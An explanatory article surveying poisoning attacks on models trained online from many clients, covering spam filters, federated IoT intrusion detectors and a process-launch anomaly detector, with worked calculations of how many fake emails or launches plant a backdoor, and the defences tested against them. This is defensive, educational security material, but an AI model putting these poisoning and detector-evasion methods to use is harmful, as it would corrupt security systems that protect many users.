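# Backdoor and denial-of-service poisoning of models trained online on data from many clients

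## Online training from many clients, and what it means to poison it

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure fits to data. Some developers keep training a model after release because the data change. Spammers reword their messages, people type new names, and companies install new software. Updating a model periodically and incrementally as new data arrive is called online training. The new data often come from the model's own users, who may number in the millions, and the operator has no practical way to vet them. An attacker who controls a few of those users' devices or accounts, or only the data that reach them, can try to corrupt what the model learns, which is called poisoning. Poisoning can plant a backdoor, which makes the model fail on inputs the attacker chose and work normally otherwise, or cause denial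 of service, which makes the model perform too poorly to use.

In these systems, a client is any party that sends material to the training process, such as a computer, phone, network gateway or person with an account. Its contribution may be raw data, a table of counts, a vote or a computed change to the model. A central party, the aggregator, combines the contributions into a global model that all the clients use. Each cycle of collecting contributions and updating the global model is called a round.

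### Pooled data and federated learning

Clients and the aggregator can divide the work in two ways, which *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* (Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal, 2020) compares. The study was done for SHERPA, an EU-funded project on the responsible use of AI. In data aggregation, the clients send their data to the aggregator, which does all the training. For example, a webmail provider retrains its spam filter on the new messages that arrive in users' mailboxes.

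In federated learning, clients train a shared model without sending their data to the server. The standard example is the phone keyboard that suggests the next word, one of the motivating cases in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018). In each round, the server picks a random subset of phones and sends them the current global model. Each phone trains its copy on what its owner has typed, then sends back the difference between the trained copy and the model it received. The server averages these differences and adds the result to the global model. The update is usually much smaller than the data used to compute it. This matters because upload speeds are limited; *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) estimates that a client can typically upload 1 MB per second or less.

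The two arrangements are not always clearly distinct. In the anomaly detector that the SHERPA researchers studied, each computer sends a table of how often one program started another, and the aggregator adds the tables up. *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems* (Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko, 2020), the second SHERPA report on the subject, treats each table as a local model and the summing as federated training, although the table is close to a plain summary of the data.

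### The averaging rule

For models with numerical parameters, the rule at the centre of federated learning is short:

new global model = old global model + (η / n) × (sum of the clients' updates)

An update is the difference that a client sends back, one number for each parameter. The global learning rate η sets how far the global model moves in one round. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' version, n is the number of clients in the system, but the sum covers only the m clients that the server selected for the round. If the server sets η to n/m, the rule replaces the old model with the average of the m local models. A smaller η moves the global model only part of the way toward that average.

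A common variant weights each client's update by the client's share of the round's training data, so a client with a tenth of the data has a tenth of the influence. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the standard form. If the aggregator relies on clients to report the size of their datasets, a dishonest client can gain influence by overstating its own.

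### What the attacker controls

Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that an attacker who controls a federated client can choose its training data, decide how it trains, edit the resulting parameters by hand before sending them, and change tactics from one round to the next. The frameworks they examined did not verify that a client had trained as instructed. The attacker controls nothing outside the compromised clients, so the aggregator applies its own rule and the honest clients train correctly on their own data. Older work on poisoning typically gave the attacker a sizeable share of the training data, whereas this attacker controls the whole training process but on only one or a few machines.

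The attacker also has only partial knowledge. A malicious client usually has a copy of the last global model, because the aggregator sends it to the clients. But it can't see what the other clients will contribute in the current round, so it has to plan for a model that will have changed somewhat by the time its own contribution is added. A spammer attacking a filter on a provider's servers knows even less, with no copy of the model and only the ability to check whether test messages get through. Even such limited knowledge may be enough to plant a backdoor. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated backdoors in face recognition models while assuming an attacker who knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data.

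An attacker can compromise an existing client, for example with malware on a phone. With thousands of devices enrolled, Bagdasaryan and colleagues see no way to keep compromised clients out by relying on the devices' own security. An attacker can also create fake clients by registering accounts or buying software licences. When one attacker controls many fake clients, this is called a Sybil attack. Both routes take money or effort, so the number of clients a realistic attacker could control is disputed.

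In the third route, every client is honest. The attacker sends an email, uploads a file or generates network traffic, and a client running unmodified software records it and passes it on. This attacker cannot edit updates and often cannot choose the labels. For instance, anyone may submit a file to a platform that collects suspected malware, but whether the file is labeled malicious depends on antivirus signatures or other outside methods.

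The few documented attacks on deployed systems mostly took this last route. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists three. In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Google's Gmail spam filter in their favour. Someone also submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, and the malware service VirusTotal began to misclassify that family. All three attacks began after the model was released and depended on its continued training. Vassilev and colleagues still consider poisoning difficult in practice, because it requires some control over training.

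### Backdoors, denial of service and evasion

Marchal and colleagues give the simplest definitions in SHERPA. A backdoor attack aims to lower a model's performance on a set of selected inputs, and a denial-of-service attack aims to lower its performance overall. (Denial of service here does not have its more familiar meaning of flooding a network with traffic.) NIST's terms make finer distinctions. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack data poisoning if the attacker inserts or alters training data, and model poisoning if the attacker controls the model's parameters, as a federated client does through the update it sends. They also name three kinds of poisoning by their effect. Availability poisoning degrades the model's overall performance and corresponds to denial of service. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a few particular inputs. Backdoor poisoning makes the model misbehave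 on any input that carries a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels pasted into an image.

NIST requires a backdoor to have a trigger, but SHERPA does not. An attack that teaches a security product to ignore one specific event is a backdoor in the SHERPA reports and would be targeted poisoning under NIST's scheme. Other authors also use the word broadly. Chen and colleagues let the "key" to a backdoor be either a pattern, such as a certain pair of glasses, or a single input, such as one photograph of a face. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe semantic backdoors, which respond to something that occurs in ordinary inputs, so nobody has to tamper with the input. For example, a classifier calls every green car a bird, or a keyboard completes a certain sentence with a certain brand. The broader usage suits online training, where an attacker often wants one existing input treated differently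 and doesn't need a trigger.

Evasion can produce the same mistake as poisoning, but the attacker leaves training alone and alters an input to the finished model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants cars that read road signs to take a certain advertisement for a stop sign. Evasion would require visibly altering hundreds of physical billboards, whereas a backdoor planted during training would make every car with the model misread the unaltered advertisement. Poisoning has this advantage only with semantic backdoors, which unaltered inputs can trigger. The same researchers point out that if the attacker must also add a pixel pattern to each image at the time of use, evasion achieves as much without interfering with training.

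Two measurements describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Chen and colleagues set the threshold for success at around 90%. Main-task accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, which a backdoor should not reduce. An attack success rate is hard to interpret without a baseline, the rate expected without a working backdoor. In one experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a failed backdoor still scored 10% because the attacker's target label was "bird" and a tenth of the images in the dataset were birds.

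A denial-of-service attack is measured by how far it lowers main-task accuracy, which makes it hard to hide. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an operator who tracks standard performance metrics will usually notice it. Those metrics can look normal for a model with a backdoor.

### Dilution

Averaging gives the honest clients some protection, though nobody designed it as a defence. Suppose 100 clients all take part, the learning rate is 1, and the honest updates to some parameter sum to zero, as they roughly do once training has settled. An attacker wants to raise that parameter by 0.5. If one malicious client sends an update of 0.5, the parameter rises by only 0.5/100 = 0.005. To get the full effect, the client must send 50, since 50/100 = 0.5. An attacker with five clients can send 10 from each.

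The attacker's ignorance of the other contributions can also weaken the attack. If the honest updates in that round sum to −20, the same 50 moves the parameter by only (50 − 20)/100 = 0.3.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed this dilution when they trained a malicious client on backdoored examples and submitted its update unchanged. Averaging cancelled most of the update, and the effect of what remained soon faded. They overcame this by multiplying the update before sending it, as in the step from 0.5 to 50. Dilution gives less protection when the training data is pooled. Chen and colleagues needed only 5 poisoned samples in a training set of about 600,000 to plant a backdoor keyed to a single face, and around 50 for one keyed to a pattern. This is probably because the network passes over every sample many times during training, until it fits even the poisoned ones, which few if any honest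 samples contradict.

An update of 50 should be easy to spot among honest updates of around 1. The aggregator could discard it, or combine the updates by a median or a trimmed mean, which give extreme values little or no weight. But honest clients are often extreme too. Data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) when every data point comes independently from the same distribution, and client data are usually far from this. *Federated Optimization* (2015) describes them as non-i.i.d., meaning that what one device holds may be far from a representative sample of the whole, and as unbalanced, since some devices hold many orders of magnitude more examples than others. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* treats both properties as essential to the federated setting. They are also much of the reason for training on client data. A keyboard model,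 for example, is meant to learn from people who write unusually, so an aggregator that discards unusual updates loses some of the information the training was meant to capture. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the data of four client computers in their own study and found four completely different distributions.

Privacy adds a second difficulty, because a model update can reveal the data behind it. Wei and colleagues show how an adversary at the aggregator who has both the update and the model can reconstruct a client's training images. Some federated systems therefore use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the aggregator see only the combined contributions. In the example above, the aggregator would learn that the updates sum to 50 but not what each client sent. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded in 2018 that this makes poisoning easier, since the aggregator can neither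 detect a malicious update nor trace it to a client. Their argument applies only to systems that use secure aggregation. An operator who pools raw data or collects readable tables of counts can inspect every contribution, but clients have less privacy.

### Why later rounds may undo the change

Honest clients can undo the poisoning of a parameter. In the next round each of them starts from the altered model and trains on its own data, and if those data conflict with the change, its update will move the parameter back towards its old value. Suppose each honest client's training removes a tenth of the error. If all 100 clients are honest from then on, the error of 0.5 shrinks to 0.45 after one round and to less than half its original size after seven. If only five clients hold data that bear on the parameter, and the other 95 send zero for it, each round removes just 0.5% of the error, and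 halving it takes about 140 rounds. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a backdoor tied to something rare can outlast one tied to something common, which honest clients keep correcting through their ordinary training.

Neural networks have a general tendency of this sort, called catastrophic forgetting. After training on a second task, a network loses much of its ability on the first. In experiments by Wei and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, a tenth of the clients were malicious and training ran for 200 rounds. When the attackers poisoned the first 120 rounds and then left, the later clean rounds repaired the damage. Attackers who were active in the last 60 rounds did more harm to the finished model. Repair was slow, though, and in some runs the poisoning stayed effective for another 30 to 50 rounds after the attack stopped.

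Vassilev and colleagues likewise report that most federated backdoors fade unless the compromised clients keep taking part, though a backdoor lasts longer if the attacker places it in the parameters the model uses least. Online training has no final round after which the model is safe, so attackers can keep taking part. A backdoor that fades is also enough for some attackers. For example, someone who wants a security product to overlook a single break-in needs the backdoor to last only until the break-in is over.

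## Poisoning through honest clients: spam filters and home network gateways

An honest client can pass on an attacker's data, as when a mail server receives the attacker's emails or a home router carries traffic from an infected camera. Researchers have worked out such attacks in detail for a spam filter and an intrusion detector. Google has reported related attempts against Gmail, in which the attackers used their own accounts.

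### How a spam filter learns from incoming mail

SpamBayes is an open-source spam filter that had over 700,000 downloads when researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, attacked it in 2008. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, assumed that an organisation filters all its users' mail with one copy of SpamBayes and retrains it periodically, perhaps weekly, on everything the users have received. The filter's model is little more than a table of word counts. The raw spam score of a word w is

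score(w) = s(w) / (s(w) + h(w))

where s(w) is the fraction of the spam emails in the training set that contain w, and h(w) is the same fraction for legitimate emails. A word that occurs only in spam scores 1, and a word that occurs only in legitimate mail scores 0. If few training emails contain the word, the filter moves its score towards a default value.

SpamBayes classifies a new message using up to 150 of the message's words, those with scores furthest from 0.5. It combines their scores into one number between 0 and 1 with Fisher's method, a statistical procedure for merging the results of independent tests. By default, it labels a message legitimate if the number is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. Nelson and colleagues consider marking a legitimate message unsure nearly as bad as marking it spam, because a filter that is unsure about everything saves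 the user no time.

In this threat model, the attacker writes the body of each attack email but not its headers, and the filter always learns the email as spam. The second restriction hardly limits the attacker, who fills the emails with words that appear in legitimate mail so that the filter raises those words' spam scores. Because the emails really are spam, even a user who sorts every message by hand will label them as spam.

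An attacker can most easily change the scores of rare words, as an invented example shows. Suppose the training set holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails. "Meeting" appears in 1,000 of the legitimate emails and 100 of the spam emails, which gives it a score of 0.09. If the attacker sends 100 emails containing the word, the score rises only to 0.16. "Plumbing" appears in five legitimate emails and no spam, so its raw score is 0, and 100 attack emails containing it raise the score to 0.95. Users would then have to receive about 95 more legitimate emails containing the word to bring the score back to 0.5. Honest data are similarly slow to correct a model trained by federated averaging on inputs that rarely appear in those data.

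### Blocking all mail, or one message

The dictionary attack is a denial-of-service attack. Each email contains a whole dictionary, so the scores of nearly all words rise and the filter starts to reject ordinary mail. The spammer hopes the user will give up on the filter and see the advertisements it used to block. Nelson and colleagues tried a standard English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups, which includes slang and common misspellings. They trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam. With 101 attack emails, about 1% of the total, the Usenet version caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate messages.

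The 1% figure understates the attacker's share of the data because the attack emails are very long. With 204 emails, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as the entire original training set. An operator who checked message lengths would notice. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and expect that attackers could adapt to such checks, for example by using only the most frequent words, but they didn't test attacks against a filter that checked message size.

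In the focused attack, the attacker wants the filter to block one particular message. In the researchers' example, a contractor wants to keep a competitor's bid from reaching a client. The contractor sends spam containing words the bid is likely to include, such as the names of the competitor, its products and its employees. This attack is a backdoor in the broad sense, although it has no trigger.

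Success depends on how well the attacker can guess the words of the target message. In one experiment the attacker sent 300 emails to a filter trained on 5,000 messages. (The paper describes this as 16% of the training set, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.) When the attacker guessed 30% of the target's words, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets, and a well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the success rate was 32%. Each of these figures comes from 20 target messages. Partial guesses work because the scores of the guessed words rise a lot, while the others fall only slightly.

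An attacker who can change the stored training data can poison a spam filter without writing any messages. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) describes attacks on a classifier of spam text messages in which the attacker only deletes or duplicates existing examples. Up to 15 such changes to a training set of 979 texts distorted what the classifier had learned about a single word, such as "your" or "send". An outsider could imitate the duplications by sending a message twice, but couldn't make the deletions.

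### Testing data before training on it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which measures how much harm each new message would do to the filter before letting the filter learn it. The operator draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from the existing mail, trains one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message, and compares their errors on the test messages. After five repetitions with fresh samples, the operator discards the new message if the average harm is too large.

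In a small test, RONI caught every dictionary attack email and rejected no ordinary spam. Each attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while none of 120 ordinary spam emails reduced it by more than 4.4, so a threshold between the two figures separated them. The margin is fairly narrow, and the researchers called the experiment preliminary. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Van Gasse (2008) replied to a suggestion that the developers implement RONI. He was a SpamBayes user who chose his training messages by hand, and he thought he was already doing something similar.

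RONI failed against the focused attack because training on an email designed to block a future bid does not measurably worsen the filter's classification of messages already in the mailbox. To detect the harm with any test of this kind, the operator would need a test message resembling the bid, which means knowing the attacker's target in advance.

The researchers also tried adjusting the thresholds of 0.15 and 0.9 after each retraining, reasoning that a dictionary attack raises the scores of all messages but leaves spam ranked above legitimate mail. The adjusted filter never marked legitimate mail as spam. But it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when attack emails made up only 1% of the training set, so users would have had to sort it themselves.

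Some web firewalls have a similar problem because they learn from live traffic what visitors normally enter in each field of a web form, then block everything else. *WAPP* (2026) tested this approach on the username field of a deliberately vulnerable practice website, using 990 legitimate training records. The learned rules became "degraded" when 0.2% of the traffic was malicious and "broken" at 0.5%, or roughly two and five requests. These labels are based on a score that combines the share of malicious requests the firewall admits with the share of its rules that admit at least one. The attack probably needs so few requests because a rule that must accept every value in its training set widens to fit a single outlier, whereas a word's spam score is an average over many emails. The test also favored the attacker by assuming that the malicious requests had already passed the firewall without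 raising an alarm.

WAPP's defence checks how a value arrived, including how many different sources sent it, how widely the requests were spread over time and whether existing attack signatures flagged them. On a dataset in which 116 of 1,196 training records were malicious, this filtering raised the measured resilience to poisoning from 53% to 90%. An older method of profiling web requests reached 62%. Unlike an accuracy test, such a check doesn't require the defender to predict which input the attacker cares about. But an attacker with enough infected computers can send the same value from many sources over several weeks.

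### False "not spam" reports at Gmail

The attacker in the SpamBayes study could make legitimate mail look like spam but not the reverse, because the filter learned every attack email as spam. To get advertisements into inboxes by poisoning, a spammer needs the filter to learn spam as legitimate mail. Webmail services let their users choose the label. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explained in *The War Against Spam*, a 2007 workshop paper, that Gmail's learning relied heavily on clicks on the "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons. Many users rarely or never clicked them, which gave more weight to those who did. Spammers were also creating thousands of accounts automatically and having people solve the CAPTCHA tests meant to keep programs out.

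An attacker who uses these buttons controls the accounts that send the reports, so the attack is not strictly poisoning through honest clients. But each contribution is only a click, which the service records. Elie Bursztein, who was leading Google's research on spam and abuse in 2016, described such attacks on Gmail in *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), a post on his website. He reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked massive amounts of spam as "not spam", and he counted at least four large campaigns between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

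Outsiders can check little of this account because the evidence is Google's internal data. Bursztein doesn't give the number of reports or accounts involved, explain how Google identified the campaigns, or say whether any of them changed the filter's behaviour. The NIST taxonomy lists a Gmail attack with a different date (around 2016) and method (sending emails), and it isn't clear whether this entry and Bursztein's account concern the same events.

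There is better evidence that spammers use this technique. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) analysed four months of votes from a large, unnamed webmail provider and found that spammers used compromised accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam, so that the computers sending it could keep operating for longer. Its detection method, which groups accounts by similar behaviour, identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false positive rate of 0.17%. The study supports the claim that spammers cast false votes on a large scale, but it doesn't confirm Bursztein's count of four campaigns or show how much the votes distorted a trained classifier.

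Bursztein recommends limiting how much any one user or internet address can contribute to the training data, for instance by giving each further report from the same user less weight. The attacker must then pay for more accounts, which also matters when developers update chatbots from users' votes. He also advises operators to run the new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic and look for unexpected changes, and to keep a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content that every new version must classify correctly before release. Like RONI, the golden dataset check can only reveal damage to the kinds of messages in its test data.

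### Infected devices behind a home gateway

With the home gateway, the attacker's data go through a further training step before they reach the aggregator. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on DÏoT, a system that detects malware on household devices such as cameras, smart plugs and weather stations. Each home's Wi-Fi router acts as a security gateway and monitors the traffic of every connected device. For each type of device, the gateway trains a neural network on the packet sequences that the device normally sends and receives. It sends this network to the aggregator, which averages the networks from all the homes, weighted by the amount of training data. The gateway raises an alarm when a device's traffic doesn't fit the resulting global model.

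The attacker infects devices in several homes, or connects its own, but does not compromise the gateways. Nguyen and colleagues consider this more realistic than breaking into gateways, which have much stronger security than typical household devices. An infected device mixes a small amount of malware traffic into its normal traffic. If the amount is small enough, the current model raises no alarm, and the gateway uses the traffic as an example of normal behaviour. Over several rounds, the global model learns to classify the malware traffic as normal. The detector then fails to detect the malware in every home that uses the model, including homes where no device took part in the attack.

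Even before any poisoning, the detector can miss malware traffic mixed with normal traffic, and the attack relies on this weakness. The researchers added malware traffic to 7,688 short stretches of normal traffic from five types of device until the detector reacted. On average, it raised an alarm only when the volume of malware traffic reached 36.7% of that of the normal traffic. An attacker can stay below that level more easily by injecting the malware traffic when the device is producing a lot of normal traffic.

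For the main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues divided the traffic of one type of weather station among 100 simulated gateways, giving each about 3,000 packets. The malicious traffic came from devices infected with Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices and uses them in further attacks. When 20 gateways had infected devices and their malicious traffic equaled 35% of their normal traffic, the attack success rate was 100%, and the global model still classified all normal traffic correctly. When five or fewer gateways had an infected device, the success rate stayed below 100% at every amount of malicious traffic tested.

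DÏoT trains a separate model for each type of device, so the attacker needs only a fifth of the gateways that contribute to one of those models. A fifth of all gateways would be hard to reach in a system that serves a whole country. For an uncommon device, a fifth may be only a few homes, and a security flaw in the device could expose all of them at once. The experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work across real homes, where people use the same device differently.

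### Defences at the aggregator

Nguyen and colleagues tested two defences with 25 poisoned gateways out of 100. The first sorted the models submitted by the gateways into two groups by similarity and discarded the smaller group. This caught the attack when malicious traffic equalled 30% of normal traffic. The attacker could evade the defence by reducing this to 20%, which made the poisoned models similar enough to honest ones to be kept. The attack success rate then reached 100% after three rounds.

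The second defence limited the size of each update and added random noise to the global model. The limit removed little from the poisoned updates, because they were similar in size to the honest updates the researchers had used to set it. With malicious traffic at 20% or more of normal traffic, the attack succeeded completely after four rounds, even at the highest noise level. That much noise also reduced the model's accuracy on normal traffic to 94.2%, so the intrusion detector raised more false alarms. Neither test shows whether the defences would hold against fewer poisoned gateways.

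More recent defences have produced mixed results. Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, simulated federated intrusion detectors with ten clients, up to two of them malicious. The attackers controlled the malicious clients and could alter both their updates and their data. Adding a fixed amount to certain traffic measurements triggered the backdoor, which made the model classify an attack as harmless. The researchers tested defences that compare each client's model with one the server trained on its own small, trusted dataset.

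The results depended on the size of the trigger. With a trigger of magnitude 0.5, the attack success rate was 40% without a defence and 10% with RepGuard, the researchers' own method. From magnitude 2 upwards, it was close to 100% with or without the defences. At magnitude 5, the defences failed on two of three datasets, but on the third they reduced the success rate from 99.9% to between 40% and 59%. With formally private training, another method based on clipping and noise, the success rate was still at least 73%.

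Tusar and Sazid also found a likely reason why earlier studies reported better results. When they let the server test each client's model with the attacker's exact trigger, which no real operator would have, the attack's success rate fell from 49% to 12%. They reran each experiment with six random starting points, after an early trial with three had shown a larger benefit on one dataset than the full set did.

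Denial of service may be easier to contain in this setting. In *BRFID* (2026), one of three clients trained on wrongly labelled traffic. Each client contributed 100 decision trees, simple classifiers that vote on whether traffic is malicious. The 200 honest trees could outvote the 100 poisoned ones, so the detector's accuracy changed by at most 0.02 percentage points. However, the experiment measured only overall accuracy, and the poisoned trees could still decide the outcome on unusual traffic that divides the honest trees.

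### Controlling the data or the client

An attacker who controls only the data can't directly choose the update a client sends. The attackers in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' study could multiply an update until it outweighed the honest ones. An infected camera can't do this, because the gateway follows the normal procedure and computes the update from all its traffic. Poisoning the model therefore requires infected devices behind many gateways, or a target on which honest clients have little data.

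The attacker must also produce data that could occur in reality. *WeiDetect* (2025), a study of federated intrusion detection, requires poisoned traffic to remain functional, even though the attackers it considers can edit the training data of the clients they have compromised. An attacker who has to send real packets may therefore be unable to use a strong trigger like those in Tusar and Sazid's experiments, if no working connection could have such measurements.

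*Entente* (2025), a federated system that looks for intruders in records of which computers on a network connect to which others, illustrates how controlling a client makes poisoning easier. In an earlier attack on a detector of this type, an outsider had to make extra, innocent-looking connections to cover each malicious one, or the detector would have noticed the malicious connections during training. An attacker who controls the client can skip the extra connections and write the malicious ones directly into its logs after collection.

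Despite these limits, the attacker doesn't have to break into a client, and many protections don't help. For example, checking that a gateway is genuine and ran the correct training program won't reveal the attack, because both are true. The poisoned update also looks normal, because honest software computed it from mostly honest data. *ProtegoFed* (2026) applies the same threat model to language models that several organisations train together on question-and-answer examples. The server and all the clients are honest, but some clients unknowingly collect examples that an attacker has published. Most of the data across the system are clean, but poisoned examples may dominate at a particular client.

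An honest client can also help with the defence. An attacker who compromises a phone controls its security software, but an uncompromised gateway can inspect its own traffic before training and discard what looks suspicious, without sending private data to the aggregator. Nguyen and colleagues suggested this filtering and making the detector more sensitive to small amounts of malicious traffic, but tested neither.

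## A process-launch anomaly detector poisoned from one computer

An attacker who controls a client, rather than just a device behind it, can write the client's contribution directly. Researchers at F-Secure, a Finnish cybersecurity company, studied this case in 2020 as part of the SHERPA project. They used a detector that learns from many computers which programs normally start which others, and tested whether an attacker on one of those computers could make it overlook a chosen event on all of them. Kirichenko and colleagues describe the work in a blog post that summarises a longer report, *D3.5 Technical Options and Interventions (Interim report)* (Kirichenko and Marchal, 2020).

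### Rare pairings of common programs

A process is a running program, and processes often start other processes. For example, when a web browser starts a PDF reader to open a file from the internet, the browser is the parent and the PDF reader is the child. These launches can reveal an intruder even when every program involved is legitimate. *ProblemChild* (2020) presents another detector of unusual parent-child pairs, aimed at attackers who "live off the land", meaning that they use ordinary software to carry out their attacks.

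In Kirichenko and colleagues' example, Microsoft Word (winword.exe) often starts other programs, and other programs often start the Windows command prompt (cmd.exe), but Word very rarely starts the command prompt. When it does, someone has probably opened a malicious document sent by email. According to the researchers, records of past attacks show that a rare pairing of two common programs is the most reliable warning sign. A pair that includes a rare program is much less informative, because software updates and installers start rare programs for harmless reasons.

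*ProblemChild* trains its model on examples of both malicious and harmless launches, while the SHERPA detector learns only which launches are usual and treats unusual ones as suspicious. F-Secure writes in an article on process launches that this approach is appealing because it requires no prior knowledge of attacks, so it can work against skilled intruders who invent new techniques. Its weakness is that the detector learns what is usual from the clients' reports, and an attacker may control one of the clients.

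### The score and the anomaly categories

The detector gives each pair of programs a score, which divides how often the pair occurs by how often it would occur if parents started children at random:

score(A, B) = (J / T) / ((P / T) × (C / T)) = (J × T) / (P × C)

Here J is the number of times A started B, P is the number of times A started anything, C is the number of times anything started B, and T is the total number of launches. A score of 1 means the pair occurs as often as chance would predict, and a score near 0 means it occurs far less often. The formula is based on pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of association that is usually the logarithm of this ratio. Marchal and colleagues also add smoothing constants to the counts, but the examples below leave those constants out.

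Suppose there have been 22,000,000 launches, with program A as the parent in 20,000 and program B as the child in 30,000. If programs were paired at random, A would have launched B about 27 times. If it has done so only once, the score is 0.037, which is very low. Now suppose an installer has run once, and its only launch was also of B. That pair's score is 22,000,000 / 30,000 = 733. The detector therefore ignores the installer and reacts to the rare pairing of common programs, as intended.

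To decide which scores are low enough to be suspicious, the detector ranks all launches by score and sets thresholds at the 10th percentile, the 1st, the 0.1th and so on. The thresholds divide the launches into anomaly categories, which Kirichenko and colleagues number 1, 10, 20 and up, with higher numbers for more suspicious launches. (Marchal and colleagues later added two categories and renumbered them from 1 to 10.) The last column below applies the percentages to the 22,478,835 launches in the researchers' simulation.

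| Anomaly category | Share of launches with a lower score | Number of launches with a lower score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% or more | at least 2,250,000 |
| 10 | 1% to 10% | 225,000 to 2,250,000 |
| 20 | 0.1% to 1% | 22,500 to 225,000 |
| 30 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 2,250 to 22,500 |
| 40 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 225 to 2,250 |
| 50 | 0.0001% to 0.001% | 22 to 225 |
| 60 or 90 | less than 0.0001% | fewer than 22 |

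A pair's category depends on its own score and on the scores of all the other launches. An attacker can make a pair look more normal by raising its score or by lowering the thresholds.

### One attacker among 247 clients

At regular intervals, the clients send the aggregator their tables of launch counts, and the aggregator returns the summed table to all of them. Kirichenko and colleagues ran the simulation on 24 hours of records from 247 real clients. The combined table covered 22,478,835 launches and 41,975 distinct pairs.

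The average client reported 91,007 launches, but one reported 5,610,402, a quarter of the total. Such differences are normal. A software developer's computer may start thousands of short-lived processes each time it compiles a program. The aggregator therefore can't treat a large table as a sign of an attack.

The simulated attacker controls one client and submits one poisoned table in one round. The attacker has found a vulnerability in a common program and plans to use it to launch another common program. The detector would normally flag that launch, so the attacker wants the next global model to treat it as ordinary on every computer. Like most malicious clients, the attacker has the previous round's global table but not the other clients' next reports. The attacker also wants to make few changes to the table, in case the aggregator rejects tables that look unusual.

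This aggregator adds the counts without dividing them, so every launch a client claims enters the global table in full, without the dilution that weakens an attack on federated averaging. Honest clients do little to counter the attack because they have hardly any launches of the target pair to report.

### Raising the count of the target pair

The attacker's most direct option is to claim that the target pair has occurred more often than it has, which changes one row of the client's table. When choosing the number to report, the attacker has to account for the fact that each fake launch of B by A also adds one to the parent count, the child count and the total.

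The earlier invented figures show the calculation. The parent count is 20,000, the child count 30,000, the joint count 1 and the total 22,000,000. Suppose the pair needs a score of 50 to look ordinary. If the attacker adds x launches, the equation to solve is

(1 + x)(22,000,000 + x) / ((20,000 + x)(30,000 + x)) = 50

which gives x ≈ 1,540. That is less than 2% of the 91,007 launches an average client reports in a day. An attacker who ignored the side effect would add only about 1,360 launches, and the score would stop at 45.

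Pairs of more common programs require many more fake launches. If both programs were three times as common, the attacker would need about 20,000 launches instead of 1,540. If they were ten times as common, no number would be enough, because the fake launches would raise the parent and child counts so much that the score would peak at about 22 and then fall.

Kirichenko and colleagues tried the attack on ten randomly selected pairs that the detector rated highly anomalous. When they added exactly the calculated number of launches, the attack succeeded about half the time. The calculation uses the previous round's counts and gives just enough launches to reach the edge of the desired category, so small changes in the honest clients' reports can leave the pair on either side. When they added 20% more launches than calculated, the attack always succeeded. In the invented example, an extra 20%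 would raise the score from 50 to about 59, which leaves room for such changes.

The number of fake launches needed varied widely. Kirichenko and colleagues report that moving the pair fshoster32.exe and chrome.exe (a background program and the Chrome browser) to category 20 took 410 fake launches, and moving it to category 1 took 3,244. For postgres.exe (a database program) launching conhost.exe (a Windows component that handles text windows), the figures were 13,683 and 145,920. The largest figure exceeds the average client's daily total, but it would add little to the busiest client's table. In general, a few hundred or a few thousand fake launches were enough if the parent or the child had a count in the tens of thousands.

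These results come from only ten pairs, but the attack's success isn't surprising, because the score is a simple formula and the attacker already has last round's value for every number in it. The 20% margin only has to cover the change from one round to the next.

### Submitting negative counts

An attacker can also raise a pair's score by lowering the parent and child counts in the denominator. The attacker can't stop honest clients from reporting their launches, so the researchers put negative counts in the poisoned table. The aggregator added these like any others, which cancelled some of the honest counts.

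This attack succeeded in 70% of cases when the goal was category 1 and in 80% when it was category 20. In some failures the score rose too little, and in others it became negative, so the detector put the pair in category 90, the most suspicious.

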